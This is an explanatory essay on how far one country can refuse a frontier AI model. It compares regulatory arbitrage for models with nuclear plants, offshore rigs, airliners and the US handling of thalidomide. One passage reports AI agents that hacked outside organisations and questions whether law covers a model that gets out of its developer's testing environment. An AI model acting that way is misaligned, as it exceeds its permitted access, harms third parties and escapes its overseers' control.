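# Can one country veto an AI model? Relocation, regulatory arbitrage and the reach of national regulators

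## What can a state refuse when it refuses an AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people use them nearly everywhere. A national veto over a frontier model is a state's legal power to stop a company from releasing it, or to stop people from offering or using it, whether the state acts before or after release.

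States have long been able to veto medicines, aircraft and power stations. An AI model, unlike these, is a file. A company can copy it in the time a large download takes, and a computer in one country can run it for a user in another with a delay the user will hardly notice. How much a refusal achieves therefore depends a good deal on the form the model takes and where its developer is based.

### The forms of a model

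An AI model is essentially its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let users reach the model over the internet, which is called hosting. Most people use hosted models through an app or a website. Businesses usually connect through an API, a programming interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's, so an airline's help desk may run on a frontier model without the passengers knowing.

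European law illustrates how many ways a model can enter a market. Many duties in the EU's AI Act depend on "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The law firm Freshfields lists the European Commission's examples, including a software library, an API, a public repository, a physical copy, a copy on the customer's own machines, a chatbot on a website and an app in an app store.

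A state can enforce a refusal more easily against a hosted model or an app than against published weights. The provider of a hosted model can switch it off for one country or for everyone, so a regulator has someone to give an order to. An app also depends on other companies, such as the app store's owner, and a state can put pressure on those too. With published weights, the regulator can punish publication and tell repositories to take the file down, but copies people have already made will keep working. Nobody can recall them, as Hogue-Spears points out in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

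A developer can also make a system available only within its own organisation, where it does real work. Kwon and Casper (2026) call this internal deployment in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). According to Kwon and Casper, in-house versions often have fewer safeguards. Some will comply with any request, and some have permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs.

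Few rules effectively constrain AI models that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper trace this gap to the usual assumption in product regulation that danger begins when a product goes on sale. A US federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would enforce its requirements only against systems that a company releases to outsiders. The laws that California and New York passed that year do mention internal use, but they require developers to provide summaries of the risk without any independent way to check them.

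Pistillo's analysis leaves open whether the EU's Act covers a developer's internal use of a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines partly answers this by treating a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The question became a practical one in 2026, when the EU began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubt about whether the Act extends to a model that gets out of its developer's testing environment. A state can therefore refuse a model's release and still be exposed to harm from it.

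### Home states and market states

A developer's home state is where it has its headquarters, most of its staff and most of its computing. A market state is any other state where people can get or use the model. The United States is the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China is the home state of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Nearly every other country is a market state for nearly every frontier model its residents use. In September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of Europe shaping the AI race, and sceptics in the European Parliament replied that most of the leading developers are based elsewhere (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026).

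The difference determines what a regulator can control. A home state's courts can reach the company's people, buildings and machines, and the state can forbid the company to send technology abroad. A market state has leverage only through what the company wants from it: customers, revenue and perhaps a local office.

A home state's decisions also affect users abroad. After an American order in June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its most powerful models, and users in Europe lost access though no European authority had refused either model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

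### Four ways round a refusal

Suppose a company in country A builds a model called Heron. A's regulator concludes that Heron gives too much help to people trying to break into computer networks, and refuses it. The company can accept the refusal or use one or more of four ways around it.

The company's mildest option is to release Heron elsewhere. It launches in countries B and C, whose laws allow this, and geofences A, blocking users there by their location. A's refusal works in that people in A cannot easily use Heron, but everyone else can, including anyone in B who wants to attack A's hospitals.

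The company may also serve users in A from servers in B, by dropping its block on them or keeping only a weak one. Only text then crosses the border. Similar worries predate frontier AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites Konstantinos Komaitis's prediction that burdensome British rules would lead hosting companies to move their servers from the UK to more lenient countries. A can still fine Heron's developer, which has its offices and bank accounts in A. If a company had neither there, A would have to resort to blocking its website or the payments to it.

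The company could instead publish Heron's weights. Within hours there would be copies in dozens of countries, including A, and the company could no longer withdraw the model even if it wanted to.

Finally, the company itself can move its headquarters, staff and computing to B, which makes A, until now the home state, one market state among many. The move alone does nothing for A's users, but it weakens A's next refusal, because the company will train Heron's successor under B's law and A's regulator will have much less to threaten it with.

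If the refusing state is instead B, which was a market state from the start, the company is already based outside B and has no need to relocate. Its cheapest response is not to launch there. This complies with B's law and changes nothing for users elsewhere.

Such manoeuvres are generally called regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how one does something so that a stricter rule does not apply. This is usually lawful, whereas a company that keeps serving country A after A has forbidden foreign providers to do so is breaking the law. Finance offers an example. In July 2017 the US securities regulator warned, in its DAO Report, that some sales of new digital tokens fell under securities law. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines the possibility that token sales then shifted across the Atlantic. A shift would be natural, since buyers anywhere could take part and moving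 a sale probably cost little, but the paper leaves room for other explanations.

OpenAI has also warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents this warning as part of a wider belief, which it disputes, that countries must give up safety rules to keep developing AI quickly. OpenAI would be subject to the rules, so its warning deserves some skepticism, but the mechanism is real enough. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already called it "regulatory flight" and proposed applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, since people are unlikely to change country for a different model and companies want their business. This amounts to advising every state to regulate as a market state. The approach works as long as the developer wants to sell there and keeps the weights private,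 but it cannot control weights in a public repository.

If every state sets different rules, companies must satisfy many regimes at once. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments and companies will have to trade off the risk of this fragmentation against the risk of arbitrage.

Leakage measures how far a refusal fails. It is the share of the refused activity that continues despite the refusal, so it depends on what the state was trying to prevent. Suppose people in A would have sent Heron ten million requests a day, and after the refusal they still send one million through foreign connections. If A wanted to stop use by people in A, leakage is 10 per cent and the refusal has largely worked. But if A wanted to stop anyone, anywhere, from using Heron to attack networks, the refused activity is use worldwide. If that would have come to 150 million requests a day, 141 million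 continue, and leakage is 94 per cent.

### Approval, filing and withdrawal

Where a state requires approval before release, a developer must apply and show its evidence, much as a drug company does. It cannot release the model until the authority approves it. If the authority does nothing, the model stays off the market.

When a state can order a model withdrawn only after release, the developer launches when it likes, and the burden is on the authority to find a fault, prove it to the standard the law requires, and act. By then businesses have built on the model and will complain about losing it. If the developer has published the weights, the authority can punish the developer but can't recall copies already downloaded.

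Compulsory filing lies between these, and its effect depends on the exact rules. If a developer only has to send in a form before launch, the authority gains information but no power to refuse. If the service cannot open until the authority accepts the filing, the filing is in effect an approval.

As of December 2026, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, and since 2 August it has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models with fines. China's power applies before release. According to Hogue-Spears, a public service able to sway opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it opens. The United States has no licensing law for frontier models and, according to Just Security, would need an existing or new statute to create a licence. But in June 2026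 its Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic had already released, which amounted to an order to withdraw them.

Most other states have not passed a law creating such a power for frontier models. The British government has an institute that studies AI safety with the companies' cooperation, but an independent regulator for frontier developers was still an option under discussion when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) appeared.

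### The safety case

An authority needs grounds for refusing a model, and one possible basis is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as an organised argument, with evidence behind each step, for why people can use a system safely enough in a "given operational context". The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also cites their use in healthcare and high-rise buildings.

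For Heron, the argument might start from the claim that the model will not materially help an unskilled person break into a hospital's network. The developer then has to explain why. Heron may be unable to do the work, or it may be able to but refuse such requests, with a monitoring system catching the ones it fails to refuse. Each explanation needs its own evidence and raises its own questions, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what Heron can do.

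A safety case applies only to a "given operational context". If it rests on monitoring, it holds for Heron on its developer's servers but not for Heron's published weights, which anyone can run without monitoring. Two of the ways round a refusal, publishing the weights and launching abroad with weaker safeguards, can therefore take the model outside the conditions that its safety case covers.

Developers prepare a safety case before a major decision and may submit it to their own board or to a regulator. The board can act on the safety case, but it is judging a product its company hopes to profit from. A regulator without the power to refuse a model can write to the developer about gaps in the evidence, but the developer can leave the hardest questions unanswered and launch anyway. If the regulator can refuse, the developer risks refusal by leaving those gaps. The power to refuse therefore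 mainly shifts the burden of proof to the developer.

The United States offers a rough example. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give federal agencies access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly authorises no compulsory licence, so officials could examine a model but not refuse it. The Commerce Department then issued its order against Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, interprets the Commerce order as an implicit threat that pushed companies to comply with later requests. That is an inference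 about motive, though it fits the sequence of events.

Even without a veto behind it, a safety case can help a company's engineers find weak points in their reasoning, and it leaves a record of what the company knew. But the effort a developer puts into the document will roughly match what it would lose from a refusal. If it can launch in another country the next day, it loses only one country's customers.

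## Why does a refusal hold for a nuclear plant or an offshore installation?

The owner of a nuclear power station can't move it to another country if a regulator refuses permission. The plant is built on one site, and the owner sells its electricity through the grid it is connected to. If the state forbids it to run, the owner can fix whatever the regulator objects to, wait, or close. Advocates of AI licensing often hold up nuclear regulation as a model, but much of a nuclear regulator's power comes from the plant being fixed in place, and no statute can make an AI model immovable.

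### A licence tied to a place

Under British law, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor unless a licence for that site is in force, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). An applicant has to show that it is competent to run a reactor and that the site is suitable. It needs both the licence and a safety report on the design before it pours the first concrete that matters to nuclear safety. The regulator can therefore stop the project at several points. It also has broad discretion over whether to grant the licence and on what terms, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

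The owner of a nuclear plant cannot sell its licence. A company that takes over the plant has to apply for its own, and the regulator expects it to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first. An owner also normally remains legally responsible for the site until the regulator confirms in writing that nothing there poses a radiation danger, even if its licence is no longer in force.

A reactor costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is running, and after an unplanned stop the owner may also have to buy electricity to meet its contracts, as the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body, notes.

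The No. 6 reactor at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant stopped in March 2012. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also owns Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in 2011. The No. 6 reactor passed a safety screening in 2017, but flaws in the plant's defences against terrorism then led to what Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor Mon* (2026) calls an effective ban on operation. The reactor restarted in January 2026, after 13 years and 10 months, but soon had to stop again. TEPCO then set commercial operation for 16 April at the earliest, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026).

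Restarting this reactor and its twin, No. 7, would raise TEPCO's earnings by an estimated ¥100 billion ($633 million) a year (World Nuclear News, *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*, 2026). That is about $870,000 a day for each reactor. At that rate, TEPCO missed out on more than $4 billion from No. 6 alone while it stood idle. This is a rough estimate, since electricity prices changed a great deal in those years.

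TEPCO also needed the consent of the governor of Niigata, the prefecture where the plant stands. Japanese law doesn't require this, but utilities do not restart reactors without it. The governor asked for new evacuation roads and close monitoring of TEPCO, among other things, and TEPCO announced that it would contribute about ¥100 billion to the prefecture (American Nuclear Society's *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2025)). That is roughly a year's extra earnings from the two reactors. So an official without a formal veto could obtain substantial concessions from a company that could not move its plant.

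A refusal also costs the state something. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) estimates that No. 6 could save Japan about 1.3 million tons of imported liquefied natural gas a year. Shutting a single reactor costs less in a country with plenty of other power stations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) models the loss of individual reactors and finds that taking one large Texas unit offline raises the regional wholesale price by only about $1 per megawatt-hour. The unit's owners would lose all its revenue, but its customers could buy power from other suppliers.

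### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in bargaining power between multinational companies and the countries that host their mines, oil wells and factories. Before a company invests, it can choose among countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot take the mine away, and the host can raise taxes or add conditions. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date once the company has invested.

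Suppose a company is considering building a $6 billion power plant in country A. The plant would bring in $700 million a year above its running costs, and the company needs $500 million a year to recover its investment with a reasonable return. Before construction, A can impose taxes and safety conditions costing up to $200 million a year. If A asks for more, the company will keep its money or build elsewhere.

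After construction, the company cannot recover the $6 billion. If A now imposes conditions costing $600 million a year, the company is left with $100 million a year. That is a terrible return on $6 billion, but closing would leave it with nothing. The most A can demand has therefore risen from $200 million a year to just under $700 million.

Companies know this and try to protect themselves in advance. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that investment treaties now let foreign investors resist renegotiation, so governments must get the original contract right. These treaties can make a refusal expensive, though they rarely reverse it. After Fukushima, Germany ordered its reactors to close early, and the Swedish utility Vattenfall took Germany to international arbitration. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay Vattenfall and three other utilities about €2.4 billion in all, but the reactors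 still closed.

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary AI model from the previous section, earns its developer $20 billion a year worldwide, and that Country B, a market state, supplies 3 per cent of that, or $600 million. If B refuses Heron, the developer loses about $1.6 million in sales a day but no longer pays for the computing that B's users needed. If that computing cost 40 per cent of the revenue from B, the net loss is about $1 million a day, a little more than TEPCO was losing on its idle reactor.

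The two refusals cost about the same per day but put very different pressure on the two companies. TEPCO lost everything the reactor could earn. Heron's developer keeps 97 per cent of its revenue and can use the idle chips to serve customers in other countries. If those customers are already waiting for capacity, the refusal may cost the developer almost nothing.

So sunk cost alone does not give a state much leverage. Training a frontier model is also a large sunk cost, but the developer can recover it in any country that allows the model, whereas a reactor's owner can recover its cost only by running it where it stands. A developer's data centres are fixed in place too, but they can serve customers almost anywhere.

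### Rigs that move

British nuclear licensing exempts reactors built into ships or other vehicles. A site licence makes little sense for a reactor that has no fixed site. The same problem is routine in offshore drilling, because much of the equipment floats. In May 2010, 68 of the 90 rigs drilling or servicing wells in the US federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico were mobile units, according to the Minerals Management Service's *Deepwater Horizon Rig Inspection Report* (2010). A Coast Guard admiral told Congress that 30 of the 57 vessels on federal leases there flew foreign flags, according to gCaptain's paraphrase of the testimony.

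A vessel's flag shows which country has registered it. That country, the flag state, sets and enforces rules on the vessel's construction, equipment and crew. The owner can generally choose the flag state, even one where it does no business.

The Deepwater Horizon looks like a clear case of regulatory arbitrage. A South Korean shipyard built the rig in 2000, originally for US registration. It flew Panama's flag until 29 December 2004 and the Marshall Islands' after that. On 20 April 2010, the crew lost control of a well they were finishing for BP off Louisiana. The explosions killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the Gulf until July.

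However, the rig's flag did not determine who could approve the drilling. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) explains that only the coastal state, which has rights over the seabed, regulates the drilling of a well. The Minerals Management Service, a US agency, approved the plan for closing off the well and was responsible for monthly inspections. The report attributes the loss of control of the well partly to departures from that plan. The Marshall Islands had an interest in stressing the limits of its own role, but the law sets this division of powers.

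The United States also had authority over the rig itself. A foreign rig cannot work on the US continental shelf until the Coast Guard judges it equivalent to one that meets American standards. In 2002 the Coast Guard found the Marshall Islands' rules generally equivalent to its own and agreed to accept Marshall Islands safety certificates as evidence of compliance, though it still carried out annual inspections.

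Coast Guard investigators concluded that the Marshall Islands had "effectively abdicated its vessel inspection responsibilities" by leaving the work to private classification societies and failing to check on them, *Professional Mariner* reports. But according to Winston & Strawn's *U.S. Coast Guard Issues its Final Action on the Deepwater Horizon* (2011), the head of the Coast Guard rejected the conclusion that the flag state had failed to ensure compliance, because the investigators had not identified a specific breach of international guidelines. He suggested that the guidelines might need improving.

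The investigators found poorly maintained electrical equipment that may have ignited the explosion, as Salerno (2011) told Congress in *BOEMRE/U.S. Coast Guard Joint Investigation Team Report*. Closer inspection by either the flag state or the United States might have caught this. The United States had the right to board the rig but chose to rely on another country's certificates. The Coast Guard later began extra inspections of the riskiest foreign rigs.

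*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) prohibit the owner of a mobile drilling rig from moving it within UK offshore waters to operate there until the authority has accepted the rig's safety case. The owner must normally submit the case at least three months in advance. These requirements apply whatever the rig's flag.

The rule works because the oil can't be moved. An owner who dislikes the rule can send the rig to Brazil, but anyone who wants the oil under British waters must use a rig that Britain has accepted. An AI developer's customers mostly stay where they are too, but the developer can serve them with a model hosted on another continent, while a rig has to be at the oil field.

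Some rigs do leave when a state refuses them work. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and critics predicted a mass exodus. Nearly two months later, 31 of the 33 deepwater rigs were still in the Gulf, according to *Gulf of Mexico* in the trade magazine Offshore. One of the two that left, the Ocean Endeavor, went to Egypt, and its owner's chief executive said the company was looking abroad "to keep our rigs fully employed" (Offshore's *Ocean Endeavor leaves GoM for Egypt* (2010)). The Pelican Institute's *Ten Oil Rigs Have Exited Gulf Since Obama Moratorium Went Into Effect* later counted ten departures. The institute opposed the moratorium, got its list from a senator's office, and blamed slow permits as well as the ban.

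If the aim was to prevent another blowout in the deep Gulf, these departures were not leakage, because the wells the rigs would have drilled there went undrilled. They would count as leakage if the aim had been to stop risky deepwater drilling altogether, since some of it continued off Africa and South America.

### What a refused plant leaves untouched

A nuclear refusal has the same limit. It stops one plant, but the company can still build in any other country that allows it. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country shut its last reactors by 1990. The refusal held completely within Italy, but in 2006 Enel, the country's largest electricity company and the former operator of its reactors, bought 66 per cent of the main Slovak power producer. With Enel's financing, the Slovak company then resumed work on two unfinished reactors at Mochovce, a few hundred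 kilometres from Italy. One of them joined the grid in 2023.

A state also cannot veto projects in neighbouring countries. Belarus built its first nuclear power station at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. Lithuania objected to the site for years and complained under the Espoo Convention, a treaty that requires countries to consult their neighbours about projects likely to cause environmental harm across a border. In 2019 the treaty's members found that Belarus had not met its obligations, in part because it had not properly justified its choice of site. Belarus carried on, and the first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020 and the second in 2023.

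Lithuania could only refuse the electricity. It had passed a law in 2017 to keep power from Astravets out of its market, and it stopped buying from Belarus on the day the plant joined the grid. Lithuanian officials complained that Belarusian power was still reaching the Baltic market through Latvia's trade with Russia. The ban reduced the plant's income but did not protect Vilnius from an accident, which had been Lithuania's original concern.

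A market state that refuses a foreign AI model is in much the same position as Lithuania.

### Ships and airliners

Regulators have long dealt with objects that move. With ships, they rely on cargo having to come ashore somewhere. In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker flying Liberia's flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its entire cargo of oil. Four years later European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, which set up a shared system of port state control, in which countries inspect foreign ships in their ports against international safety and pollution rules, whatever flag the ships fly. Other regions have since made similar agreements.

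Inspectors who find a serious defect can detain the ship until the owner fixes it. They record the result in a shared database, and ships are inspected more often if they or their flags have bad records. A ship that collects too many detentions can lose access to ports across the region. If ships could always unload at the next port along the coast, their owners would have little to fear from any single inspector. Ships can still escape by trading where inspection is lax, as many of the ageing tankers that carry Russian oil under sanctions do.

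The country where an aircraft manufacturer is based certifies each new type of aircraft, and other countries generally accept that certificate after a lighter review of their own. They can stop accepting it at any time, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Two of these airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed a day later. The United States, Boeing's home state, waited until 13 March, after most other large aviation markets had acted.

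The countries also ended the grounding separately. The US regulator cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020. The European regulator did its own review and cleared it in January 2021 with extra conditions, including a ban on certain high-precision landing approaches. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023, about two years after American ones.

No country needed American permission for any of this, since an airliner can't serve passengers in China unless it can land there. Each grounding also lost Boeing sales and customers, which gave it a reason to answer questions from foreign regulators. Refusing a hosted AI model would have some of the same effect on a developer that wants to sell in the refusing state. But the refusal would be harder to check, because an inspector can see whether a 737 MAX is on the runway, while a regulator would have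 to monitor internet traffic or trust the developer's account to find out whether people are still using Heron.

The table compares these objects with the two forms in which most frontier models reach users.

| Feature | Nuclear plant | Drilling rig | Ship | Airliner | Hosted AI model | Published AI weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it move to another country? | No | Yes, over weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes, by copying | Yes, anyone can copy them |
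| Must it be in the state to serve people there? | Mostly, though power lines cross borders | Yes, above the oil field | Yes, in port | Yes | No | No |
| What does the state control that cannot move? | The site and the plant | The oil field | The port | Runways and airspace | Access to its customers | Very little |
| What does one refusal cost the owner? | Everything the plant earns | Income until the next contract | Trade through that state's ports | Sales and routes in that state | Revenue from that state | Often nothing |
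| Can the owner still stop it after launch? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can harm arrive from outside the state? | Yes, as fallout | Yes, as an oil slick | Yes, as a spill | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

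## What did the US refusal of thalidomide protect?

Medicines are a harder test of a national veto than nuclear reactors because pills are easy to carry across borders. The best-known test is thalidomide, a sedative that the United States refused to approve while dozens of other countries allowed it.

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957. It helped patients sleep without a hangover, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) counts 46 countries where companies marketed it, while UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* gives more than 20 for the period of the American review. If a woman took it early in pregnancy, it could stop her baby's arms and legs from growing, and it often damaged the heart, ears or eyes.

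### What Kelsey asked for

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, had joined the agency the month before. She recalled in *Autobiographical Reflections*, her memoir for the FDA, that her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

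Under the law of the time, the FDA had sixty days to object to a new drug. If it didn't, the company could start selling. But a reviewer could block approval by replying that the application was incomplete, and the company then had to try again. Kelsey and her colleagues kept Merrell waiting this way for more than a year.

The FDA reviewers first objected to the quality of the evidence. Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, and Kelsey thought most of the reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, so their survival at large doses was weak evidence that the drug was safe for people.

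Early in 1961 Kelsey read a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal* about peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. The damage was possibly permanent. British labels had carried a warning about it since August 1960, according to HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026), but Merrell did not mention the warning when it later applied. Kelsey asked Merrell to check with its American investigators for similar cases.

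She also asked about pregnancy. If the drug could damage an adult's nerves within a few months, it might well harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Kelsey had studied quinine's effects on embryos, and doctors had recently found that some hormones they gave to prevent miscarriage had masculinised baby girls. Merrell's only study covered late pregnancy. The company offered to print a warning on the label but would not do another study. It wanted approval quickly because sedatives sold best at Christmas, but it missed both Christmas 1960 and Christmas 1961.

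In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz publicly linked thalidomide to a surge in babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal took the drug off the German market on 26 November. Merrell told the FDA four days later but didn't withdraw its own application until 8 March 1962.

Strictly speaking, then, the FDA never rejected thalidomide. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that delay and luck saved the United States, not foresight. They also repeat a story from a later colleague of Kelsey's, that she had lost part of the file and kept asking for more information to hide it. This is hearsay, and it doesn't explain the questions about nerve damage or the faults that the other two reviewers found. But they are right about the foresight. Kelsey herself said that her objections were "really on theoretical grounds" and that the news from Germany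 surprised her. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who went to Germany to investigate, thought the drug could have passed under US law, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*

Kelsey didn't need to foresee the birth defects. Merrell had to show that its drug was safe, so a reasonable doubt was enough to hold it back. Once a drug was on sale, the FDA had to make a case against it, and Kelsey called withdrawing an approved application "quite a tedious procedure". Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1962) that the government had no power to remove a new drug from the market at once, even when it was an immediate hazard.

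### Counting the children

Nobody knows how many children thalidomide injured. *TIME*'s *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported close to 8,000 in August 1962, and later estimates exceed 10,000, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*. These figures leave out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage.

The US count of abnormal births rose as officials looked harder. On 7 August 1962 the health department announced that it had found none among the patients in Merrell's trials. Later that month the FDA knew of three, one of which it attributed to another cause. By 13 September it had reports of at least ten, according to *FDA Says Some U.S. Mothers Took Thalidomide*. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* gives the FDA's final figure as 17, while Hooper and Henderson give 12.

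The writer Jennifer Vanderbes thinks all of these figures are far too low. After tracking down survivors, she estimates that thalidomide injured a couple of hundred American babies, of whom about 100 are still alive, according to Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide's Secret History and Harms in the U.S*. Few of them can prove that the drug caused their injuries, because their mothers' doctors kept no proper records. Courts have also had trouble with the later claims. In December 2025 a federal judge asked the Justice Department to investigate a law firm over several thalidomide suits that a court-appointed official had found it filed in bad faith, according to Law360's *JOHNSON et al v. SMITHKLINE BEECHAM CORPORATION et al*. The true American number is therefore between 17 and a few hundred.

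Canada is a useful comparison because Merrell sold the same brand there for almost a year. *TIME* reported at least 56 Canadian cases. The United States had about ten times as many people, so Canada's rate would have produced at least 560 American cases. The FDA counted 17, or 3 per cent of that. Vanderbes believes the American total is about the same as Canada's, which implies that Canada's was well above *TIME*'s early figure. Even then, the American rate per head would be about a tenth of Canada's. Measured by injured children, leakage was probably between 3 and 10 per cent. The refusal may have prevented more injuries than this comparison implies, because Merrell had hoped to start selling in the United States several months earlier than it did in Canada.

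### Samples and suitcases

Most of the thalidomide that reached the United States came from Merrell itself. The law let companies give an unapproved drug to doctors for testing without first showing the FDA that it was safe to test. Merrell handed out more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,267 doctors. Its salesmen told them approval was close, and some doctors understood that they didn't need to keep careful records. The doctors gave the drug to nearly 20,000 patients and passed samples on to colleagues.

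By the FDA's count in August 1962, 3,760 of those patients were women of childbearing age and 624 were pregnant. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of pregnant women at 207 or more. The patients often didn't know that the drug was experimental.

The warning then spread slowly. In December 1961 Merrell wrote to only 37 doctors, the ones whose names the FDA had. The agency asked for the full list of doctors in April 1962, and most Americans first heard of the danger in July, when the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story about Kelsey. About five girls with similar limb defects were born in one Cincinnati hospital in 1962, one of them in August. If thalidomide caused her defects, her mother probably took it around December 1961, after the German withdrawal.

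Travellers also brought thalidomide into the US. In about half of the FDA's 17 cases, the mother had obtained the drug overseas. Sherri Chessen, who presented a children's television programme in Arizona, took tablets that her husband had bought in London on a school trip. She became pregnant in May 1962, five months after the drug was withdrawn in Britain, and learned what the tablets were only after reading a newspaper article about thalidomide. She eventually went to Sweden for an abortion.

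Congress and the FDA soon closed the larger gap. Under the 1962 drug law and the rules that followed in 1963, a company has to send the FDA its evidence before it tests a drug on people, and patients have to consent.

### Would the same refusal work for an AI model?

The US refusal worked mainly because thalidomide caused harm only where it was taken. A pregnant woman in Hamburg who took it put her own child at risk, but nobody in Chicago, so the United States could protect American families without West Germany's agreement.

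Some AI models would do harm in the same way. If a companion chatbot leaves many of its users lonelier, a country that refuses it protects its own residents, whatever its neighbours do. The imaginary model Heron is different because it is good at breaking into computer networks, so people using it abroad could harm people in a country that had refused it, as if a sleeping pill taken in Hamburg could injure a child in Ohio. The American refusal of thalidomide is no precedent for harms of that sort.

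The analogy also weakens because an AI model crosses borders more easily than a drug. The tablets that Chessen's husband brought home could supply one household for a while. Patients use up tablets, so importing thalidomide on a national scale would have taken crates, a distributor and pharmacists willing to sell an unapproved drug. People can use Heron nationwide without any of these, by downloading its weights or reaching it on a foreign server.

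People also had little reason to get around the refusal of thalidomide. HeinOnline quotes a 1962 letter to *The Lancet* whose writer thought that many of the women hadn't needed a sedative and that older sedatives would have served most of the others. Ordinary users of a refused AI model may be just as content with an approved one. A criminal who wants Heron because it can do what the approved models can't will try much harder to get around a refusal.

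An AI regulator could be better placed than Kelsey was to see who has used a product. Merrell's doctors often couldn't say whom they had treated, and nearly 200 FDA staff had to help trace the tablets. The provider of a hosted model can log every request, though a regulator would still need access to the logs. But thalidomide's injuries were so unusual that a cluster in one hospital stood out, whereas a fraudulent email written with Heron looks much like any other. Investigators may therefore know that attacks are rising without knowing which model was used. If the attackers ran downloaded weights, investigators would probably have no logs either.

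AI has a close equivalent to the gap that Merrell used for its samples, because developers can use a model in-house or give it to selected customers before any public release. The later American drug rules suggest closing this gap by requiring evidence before trials begin as well as before sale.

Much of the protection in Kelsey's case came from the warning from abroad. Her sixty-day letters delayed approval while doctors in Britain, Germany and Australia found out what the drug did. Hooper and Henderson write that under a policy of delay, "consumers in other countries will act as our coal mine canaries". This is an uncomfortable way to be safe, and not every country can do it, since some country has to go first. Delay also keeps good products from people who need them. Hooper and Henderson cite the economist Sam Peltzman's finding that approvals of new drugs after 1962 ran 61 per cent below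 what he had projected. Hooper advises drug companies, and the figure reflects the new requirement to prove that drugs work as well as the safety rules, but the harm to patients who go without useful drugs is real.

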